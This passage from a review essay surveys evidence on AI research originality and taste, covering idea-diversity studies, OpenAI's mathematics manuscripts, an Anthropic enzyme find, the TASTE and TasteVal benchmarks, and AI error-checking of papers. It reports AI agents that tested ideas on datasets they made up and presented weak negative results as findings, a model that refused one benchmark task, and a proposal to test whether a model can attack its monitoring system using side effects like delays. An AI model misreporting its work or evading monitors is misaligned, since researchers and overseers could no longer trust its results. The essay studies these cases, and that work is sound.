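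*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also compares models with people. On the same scale, where 1 means identical in direction, answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, those from different models 0.750, and those from different people 0.657. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person. The human figure is based on only about three people per prompt.

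These numbers are easy to over-interpret. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and two texts about time will resemble each other more than a text about time and one about cooking. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs passed the similarity threshold of 0.8 that the original study treated as convergence. Ordinary pairs of model answers passed it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but a good part of the effect comes from answering the same question. Changing the prompt also made the answers more diverse. The criticism applies less to the multilingual comparison, where people and models answered the same prompts. Si and colleagues also used a cut-off of 0.8, so their count of 200 distinct ideas may be too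 low, although they chose the cut-off after looking at examples.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine models. For each paper, the researchers identified four to eight earlier papers it had probably built on. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to the models and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified every idea, human or AI, by why it was worth pursuing and how it would make its contribution.

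| | Human ideas | Ideas from the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| The method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

The models relied heavily on what Boden calls combination, and much less often proposed to explain a puzzling result, measure something new or expose a failure. Many of their ideas were good individually. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, were about as specific as the human ones and slightly less formulaic. Chen and colleagues saw the narrowness only when they looked at thousands of ideas.

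The set-up probably exaggerated the difference. A model given a handful of papers and told to find gaps across them will naturally propose connecting them, whereas the human authors started from everything they knew and perhaps from a surprising laboratory result. It would be worth repeating the experiment with a single paper or with raw data. Still, developers of AI research systems often give them papers in much the same way, so the bias matters in practice even if a different prompt would reduce it.

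### Results from actual research

Proposals are only indirect evidence that a model can produce original scientific ideas. A correct and useful result from a model is stronger evidence than any rating of its proposals, provided that the result was new and the model supplied the new part. The main recent cases differ on both points.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the idea | Who checked it |
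|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | People; OpenAI put existing open problems to the model | The model, for most results | A proof checker for many; OpenAI; outside mathematicians have only begun |
| The enzyme system found with Claude | Anthropic's biologists chose the type of enzyme | An AI agent noticed the pattern, but a Copenhagen group says it had found it earlier | Anthropic, so far without peer review |
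| The Chalmers yeast laboratory | The research group | AI agents, using patterns that another program had found in data | The group's own automated laboratory |
| Two machine learning research questions | The authors of two unpublished papers | The AI agent | The same authors, who rejected both results |

#### The mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports exceptions, including a result about the Riemann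 zeta function whose write-up people edited for readability.

If a large share of these results hold up, they are the best evidence so far that models have original ideas. A correct solution to an open problem must contain something new, even if only an untried combination of known techniques, because there is no existing proof to copy.

But someone has to check that the problem was really open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that keeps the list, replied that "open" there only meant that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but isn't a discovery.

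The newer manuscripts have better support. OpenAI supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. This check doesn't establish whether the formal statement captures the original problem, whether someone had already proved it or whether it is important. Not every manuscript has a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative's estimate, reported by the news site Retraction Watch, that about half the results were released without full verification.

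Within a day, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an excellent record for human mathematicians, but the count comes from one day of OpenAI's own auditing. Independent review of hundreds of papers will take much longer. The panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

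A correct proof may also be less useful if mathematicians can't understand it. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Such a proof settles whether a statement is true, but mathematicians often value a proof for its methods, which they can't reuse if they can't follow them.

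Credit is also contested. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. It said the model worked for 88 hours, and formalising and verifying the proof took another 17. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age. If the decisive idea came from people, the result would be much weaker evidence of the model's creativity, even with a flawless proof.

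#### The enzyme system

The same issue arose in biology that month. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic suspects the system could be a new gene-editing mechanism, but nobody has yet shown what it does.

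Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years without publishing. For three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that this information ended up in the training data. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports.

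Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new to the world. The agent's idea could have been new to it, as Anthropic's account implies, even if it wasn't new to the world, as Mestre's account of his earlier research implies. The agent's creativity would be in doubt only if the Copenhagen findings had somehow reached the model, and outsiders can't check whether they did without access to the training data.

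The biologists chose the enzyme and the database, but they didn't tell the agents to look for a repeating pattern. Picking it out of so many sequences took something like an eye for discrepancies, though one success among 950 agents is little evidence of how reliable any of them is.

#### The yeast laboratory

Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden could check its system's ideas more simply, by testing them straight away. In *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (2025), the group connected language-model agents to a laboratory that grows yeast and measures its chemistry automatically. A separate program found patterns in existing data, and the agents turned them into hypotheses and experiments within limits the researchers had set. Among other results, the group reported that glutamate strengthened the growth-slowing effect of a compound called spermine.

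This is a modest finding about a well-studied organism, but the chain from hypothesis to test is unusually clear. The agents' narrow scope made this possible. People had already chosen the organism, what to measure and what form a hypothesis could take.

#### Two rejected papers

An AI agent did badly in a test that gave it much more freedom. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full web access. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

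The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help. Originality scored 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other, and no other criterion scored higher for either paper. The initial directions closely resembled those the human authors had pursued.

The problems came later, when the agents tested their ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the complaints that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to nearly all the same failures.

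Kirgis and colleagues' evaluation used only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. The team also hasn't yet reported results for the newer models it plans to test. But it reported every run it graded, which gives the evaluation an advantage over earlier claims that AI papers had passed peer review. A company can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in.

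Their result fits IdeaTaste's surprisingly well, despite the stronger model and much larger budget. In both studies, the models found sensible directions but fell short at turning them into a specific piece of research. Part of that shortfall is in experimental taste, and part is in thinking of something else to try when the first plan fails, a kind of creativity that ratings of a one-page idea don't measure.

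### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that developers were training the wrong ability. He had been an excellent student because school rewarded him for giving expected answers to other people's questions, but when he began research he found he was an average scientist. Wolf saw language models as an extreme version of that student. They are good at filling gaps in existing knowledge, but major discoveries often start with someone who doubts what everyone else believes, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre. Difficult benchmarks don't test for this kind of doubt, since their questions already have answers.

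Progress since then has made part of Wolf's argument look dated. A proof that settles a problem open for decades isn't an expected answer. Kuhn's normal science also consists largely of answering other people's questions, and people accept that it can be original. The recent successes do support the rest of Wolf's claim, which concerns the choice of question, because people posed the mathematical problems, chose the enzyme family and decided what the yeast laboratory would study.

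The best reply is that asking questions may not require a special ability, since new questions are easy to generate and, as Boden expected of ideas in general, harder to evaluate. IdeaTaste's agents chose their own problems and came closer to human researchers on problems than on approaches. The enzyme search started from a vague request and ended with a specific question about what a strange piece of DNA does. Developers mostly ask models for answers, which are easier to check, so the shortage of good questions from AI partly reflects what people have asked for.

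This reply is incomplete, because the problems that IdeaTaste counted as matches were ones researchers were already working on, while Wolf was talking about questions that a field has overlooked or dismissed. There is no documented case of a model posing a question of that sort that later proved important. Recognising one might take years, so the absence is weak evidence about what current models can do. Still, the case for AI originality rests mainly on solutions. To show similar originality in posing questions, a model would have to generate unusual ones and judge correctly which were worth pursuing.

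## Can current models judge which research is worth doing?

Current models are good at choosing experiments when they get a score after each one, but there is little evidence that they can tell a promising research proposal from a weaker one. Most of the evidence comes from two tests. In TasteVal, a model works on a fixed problem and chooses one experiment after another, and the best model now does better than human experts. In TASTE, a model reads two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred, and most models do no better than guessing.

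### Predicting what researchers prefer

TASTE covers only AI safety, the study of how to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that could have motivated these proposals and added some questions of their own. The same model then wrote new proposals for answering the questions. The result was 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal was to test whether a model could attack the system monitoring it more successfully if it could see side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

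Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as one from an experienced full-time researcher). For each question, four of them scored the proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

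The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had strong confidence after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The model has to pick the one this researcher scored higher.

### How far the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues checked whether the preferences were more than one person's opinion, which would make a poor answer key. They compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. The table shows how often both sides preferred the same proposal out of two that answered the same question. Guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time.

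| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% with both discussion and filtering for confidence, but neither did much by itself. Discussion alone lowered agreement slightly, to 49%, and filtering alone raised it to 59%. The difference between 59% and 68% could be chance, because the higher figure comes from only 58 comparisons. One sign that the discussions added something is that averaging the two partners' original scores, which should also cancel out some errors, gave only 57%.

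Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement more, from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question (though on only 18 comparisons) and from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions.

Baig and colleagues put human agreement on the finished test at 77%. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the researchers in the other pair, then checked whether the two scores ranked the proposals in the same order as the label. A more usual method counts only researchers who scored both proposals. They report in their summary of the work that this method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 proposal pairs. Four proposals appear ten times each, and agreement drops to about 70% on the 52 pairs without them.

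These labels come only from cases where researchers tend to agree. Across all the proposals, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. This could be because there was no right answer, but researchers with some real ability could also agree this rarely. If one of two proposals really is better and each researcher independently picks it 62% of the time, two researchers would agree on 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%, of pairs. A test built from their unfiltered preferences would then be mostly noise, despite their ability.

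The discussions give some idea of which disagreements had a right answer. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 of the disagreements by main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time and care would resolve many of these. Running the experiment could settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, but not the 21% that came from weighting or combining importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

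In a small blind trial, two groups of competent judges disagreed widely about the same proposals. In December 2025 the team, who work in the field, generated 40 proposals with a language model, picked the two they considered best, and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship without saying where they came from. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are too few to prove much.

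The labels also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three supplied 79. A model that scored 90% on TASTE would mostly have learned to predict three people's judgments, though other researchers agree with them fairly often.

### How the models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, higher than Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026 and scored 51%.

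With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking means little. Even first place could be luck, since if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Small changes to the instructions also moved some scores by as much as the gap between first place and chance. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked for its own judgement instead of a prediction of the researcher's.

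Fable 5's result is probably not all luck. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both versions.

Some of the gap between models and people may come from models misreading the task. Judges are supposed to ignore how well a proposal answers its question, because all the proposals answer theirs well enough. Models often judged this anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, not far below the researchers' 76%. It was right on only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. The 69% may overstate Fable 5's ability, though, since it scored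 61% on the same 74 pairs with the questions hidden.

The models also seemed to weigh their own judgements wrongly when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was more novel. The models' judgements of novelty matched the researchers' preferences moderately well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but had little relation to the models' own choices. Their judgements of importance strongly predicted their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but barely predicted the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). If this holds up on more proposals, the models can detect at least one quality that researchers value but give it little weight in their own choices.

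The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models worked alone. The proposals also all came from one model and one field. TASTE therefore covers a small part of strategic taste and doesn't test how well a model would choose between very different research programmes, as a laboratory might have to.

### Measuring the choice of experiments

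TasteVal uses measured outcomes instead of researchers' opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn have one model, the Researcher, plan experiments and a coding agent, the Coder, run them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. A third model rejects instructions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. A Researcher therefore gains nothing from being a better programmer and can't rely on the Coder's judgement.

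The eight tasks are secret so that developers can't train models on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they didn't use. The Researcher receives about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and picks 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in each language. There are 1.2 billion tokens of German and 12 million of Zulu, but each language counts for a ninth of the score. The Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the German, how many times to repeat the Zulu, and which of these questions to investigate with the first few hours of processor time.

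Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts to do the same tasks as the models, with the same Coder and 40 hours on a graphics processor. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The 20 models had six attempts at each task, so the test compares a model's average result with the best human result.

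Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed to reach a score / processor hours the model needed to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever run ended lower, and that run counts as having used its full 40 hours. In their example, the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If a model instead finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. The averages are geometric, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x.

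The comparison doesn't work when one side is far ahead. For example, all models that end below the expert's first result on a task would get the same multiplier on that task. So Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5) was closest in release date, and converted the result into expert units.

They also report a simpler measure, the performance multiplier, which doesn't account for time. It puts a weak baseline solution at 0 and the expert's final score at 1.

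| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
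| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed its result. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

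### Why the two measures grow at different speeds

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier for the same runs doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

The main reason is probably that progress on these tasks slows during a run. Early experiments find the large improvements and later ones take much longer to find small ones, so a slightly better final score can represent many hours of work. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.25x. A later model that reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.1 has a multiplier of 4x. The final score has risen by 22% and the compute multiplier sixteenfold. The actual results show a smaller difference of the same kind. From GPT-5.2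 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier rose by about 60%.

The compute multiplier is more informative for a company that wants the same results with fewer processors, while final scores are more informative for one that wants results nobody could get before. Forecasts that extend the trend in one measure will be very different from forecasts that extend the trend in the other.

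The faster trend is also based on less than ten months of model releases. Jaffe and Sherburn used a statistical procedure to estimate when the trend changed, and the result was 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. When they repeated the analysis on resampled data, they got that date 48% of the time and usually the date of a nearby release otherwise. The rate was more stable, with a typical value between 2.5 and 3.0 months under every variation they tried, including comparing all models directly with the experts. They found no clear acceleration in final scores, but the data are too noisy to rule one out.

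### Is this taste or just optimisation?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model optimises a score, which is not what most scientists mean by taste. The Researcher sees a validation score after each submission and can keep whatever raises it. Someone else chose the problem and decided what would count as success. When John Bolton singled out the 21 cm measurement, he had no score to guide him, and nobody had chosen the problem or defined success for him.

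Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this in their paper. They claim to measure only experimental taste, and they list the choice of problems among the things they leave out. They also write that progress on their tasks has come mostly from shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods.

Their own analysis of originality supports the objection. They had Fable 5 sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes: tuned versions of an existing recipe, new combinations of published components, submissions that changed a component, and submissions with a component that nobody had published. None fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But none of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% were tuned versions of an existing recipe, 72% were new combinations and 8% changed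 a component. The tasks apparently reward invention too little, or allow too little time for it, to show whether a model can invent.

Still, optimising with few attempts takes judgement. A run has room for only a few dozen experiments, so a model can't try everything. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Recent models more often keep finding improvements late in a run. Fable 5.1 still improved after the 30-hour mark in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

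Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models depend on the score. For four of the tasks, they hid the validation data and the scoring method, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.06x. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts they were measured against had seen their own scores. If the drops are real, the models lose about half their efficiency when the score is hidden.

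They kept it by getting feedback from test sets they built themselves, which both models did in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of experimental taste, and Opus 5, the newer model, did it better here. The task still told them what kind of solution to produce, so this is some way from an open research question.

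The transcripts also show a weakness that isn't visible in the scores. In the strongest human runs, the experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea halfway, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per run. Fable 5.1 still reached a higher average score than the experts, perhaps because these habits only slightly lower a final score on new data. Mistaking noise for an effect is a much more serious error in a published paper.

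More thinking may improve such habits. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5 that had to keep generating text between experiments until it reached 200,000 tokens or the current experiment finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times that of ordinary Opus 5, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

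### Two tests without feedback

Two smaller tests asked for judgement without any scores along the way, and in both of them the models did less well.

TastyBench tests strategic taste. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over the first 15 months. Models then read a short description of each paper's core idea and judged the papers in pairs, and these judgments were combined into a second ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking about equally badly, and longer technical summaries didn't help much. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, but those sections often discuss results that nobody had when choosing the project.

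The developers didn't have people take the test, so it can't show that models are worse than researchers. Citation speed is also only a proxy for a paper's value. None of the three models was trained specifically for the task, unlike the model that Tong and colleagues trained on citations.

The other test concerns experimental taste. Its developers took four recent AI safety papers and hid everything except the main claim. They asked seven models to propose up to 64 experiments that the rest of the paper might contain. Another model then checked which of the real experiments they had named. The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, the models named all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of another's seven. The older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers.

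The test uses too few papers to rank the models reliably. As with IdeaTaste, a proposal that matches nothing in the paper may still be good, because there are many ways to support a claim. But like TasteVal, the test measures how well models choose experiments for a given problem, and the newest model had no visible advantage.

### Why the results conflict

Seven models took both TASTE and TasteVal. Their results have almost nothing to do with each other, with a rank correlation of about 0.07.

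| Model | Compute multiplier on TasteVal | Accuracy on TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |

Some of this is noise, because TASTE has too few pairs to separate a model that scores 55% from one that scores 48%. A real relationship could therefore go undetected with only seven models. But a strong one would probably have shown up, since Opus 5 is about ten times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on TasteVal and a 20-point gain on TASTE would have been hard to miss.

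Differences in feedback explain both results better than differences in what the tests measure. On TasteVal, a model can make a poor first choice, see the score and correct itself a few dozen times. On TASTE and with the redacted papers, it has to choose well without learning anything from the outcome. The tests do measure different parts of taste, since TasteVal fixes the problem and TASTE compares whole projects, but this doesn't explain why Fable 5 had no advantage in choosing experiments for the redacted papers. From the verifier's law, one would also expect models to do better with feedback if developers have trained them mostly on tasks that can be checked quickly, though Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading companies may not yet train for experimental taste directly.

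The tests also differ in what counts as a correct answer, which is a measurement in TasteVal and a researcher's preference in TASTE. Others share that preference about three-quarters of the time. A model with excellent judgement but unusual priorities would do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE.

A test by Jaffe and Sherburn helps to separate these explanations. They took 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs and asked models to predict each score in advance, given the earlier experiments in the run and their results. As on TASTE, the model has to judge an experiment without running it, but here its answer is checked against a measured result. They expressed the errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and because identical experiments vary randomly, the lowest possible error was about 0.21. The best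 recent models were about halfway between the two, and models have improved steadily since GPT-4 Turbo.

So models have some ability to judge an experiment in advance when the question is narrow and they can see related results. This makes it less likely that they fail on TASTE only because they can't run experiments. The noisy labels, the breadth of the question and the lack of earlier results could all contribute, and no existing test varies these factors one at a time.

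A better test of strategic taste would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. The fellowship's projects usually take two people four months, so carrying out TASTE's 50 proposals would take about 33 years of researchers' time. AI agents might do much of the work more cheaply, but someone would still have to judge which of the finished projects mattered.

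## Do current models notice when a result does not fit?

When asked to check a paper, the best current models find most of the errors that researchers have planted in it. They find about half of the known mismatches between papers and their code. They are less reliable in their own experiments, where they often note that a result doesn't fit and then carry on as if it did. There is hardly any evidence on whether they can tell a mistake from a discovery.

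### Finding errors in a paper

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a test built from 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the 91.

A year later the results looked much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

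Much of the rise from 21.1%, however, comes from differences between the tests rather than progress. Son and colleagues' grader required the model to give the right location, while the newer grader accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. The 21.1% also includes duplicated images, which o3 never found. When given four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs.

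When researchers plant errors in papers, they get more test cases and know more clearly which errors a model should find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, ranging from a flipped sign to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Of the twelve systems they tested, their own, Skepthical, did best on astrophysics with 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on machine learning with 81.1%. Language models did most of the grading, and a person checked their grades on only one paper.

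Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, which a reader can notice only by knowing what should have been there. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure, and no system pointed out that they were missing.

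These tests give less information about false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real, though most were minor. This casts some doubt on SPOT's figure of 6.1%, because Son and colleagues counted every reported mistake that wasn't on their list as false. If published papers typically contain several small mistakes, some of those reports were probably right.

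| Test | Errors | Best share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, ten fields | 91 natural | 21% | 94% of reports were not on the list |
| Jayaram and colleagues, mathematics and computer science | 29 natural | 90% | Not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI | 90 planted | 60% | 17% of 316 reports on published papers |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | 3% of 106 reports on unaltered papers |
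| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 13% of 69 reports on unaltered papers |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |

Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had used an earlier version of their tool before submitting to two conferences. Only 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other called its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Over 90% still found it helpful, presumably because authors can dismiss a false alarm quickly and finding a real error is very useful.

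### When most alarms are false

A checker can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1 claim in 100 is faulty, and a checker flags 80% of the faulty claims and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right.

Finding every fault would raise this to only 17%. Cutting the wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% of sound claims would raise it to 62%. When errors are rare, avoiding wrong flags therefore matters more than catching the last few faults. The table doesn't show how often checkers flag sound claims, because its false alarm figures are shares of the reports, not of the sound claims.

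The same checker's flags are much more likely to be right where errors are common. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a model audited datasets compiled from the scientific literature in which 15% of the records were wrong. It flagged 72% of the wrong records and 2.5% of the correct ones, so 84% of the records it flagged were wrong. If only 1% of the records had been wrong, the same rates would have reduced that share to about 23%.

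### Comparing a paper with its code

Checking a paper against its code is harder, because the model has to understand two long documents before it can compare them. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from user complaints on GitHub and from attempts to reproduce published work. In one, the paper described scaling and shifting a network's values by learned amounts, but the code first squeezed both amounts into the range 0 to 1. The two best of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the mismatches.

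False alarms were a smaller problem than missed mismatches. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' reports by hand and added the confirmed ones to the known cases, which gave 129 mismatches. GPT-5 found 51% of these, and 12% of its reports were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41%, and 5% of its reports were false. The models probably found a smaller share of all the mismatches in these papers, since the 129 don't include any that everyone missed.

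Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out. *Dude* (2026) attributes the difficulty with mismatches to models searching in only one direction. They tend to take each claim from the paper and look for matching code, but never start from an odd line of code and check whether the paper mentions it. *Dude* proposes having separate agents search in each direction.

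When the models were not given the paper, they still found about half as many real mismatches as they did with it. They may have remembered the paper from training, or used summaries that came with the code. Most of the leading models did worst on the most recent papers, which suggests that remembering a paper helps. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the models on new research.

### Noticing problems in their own experiments

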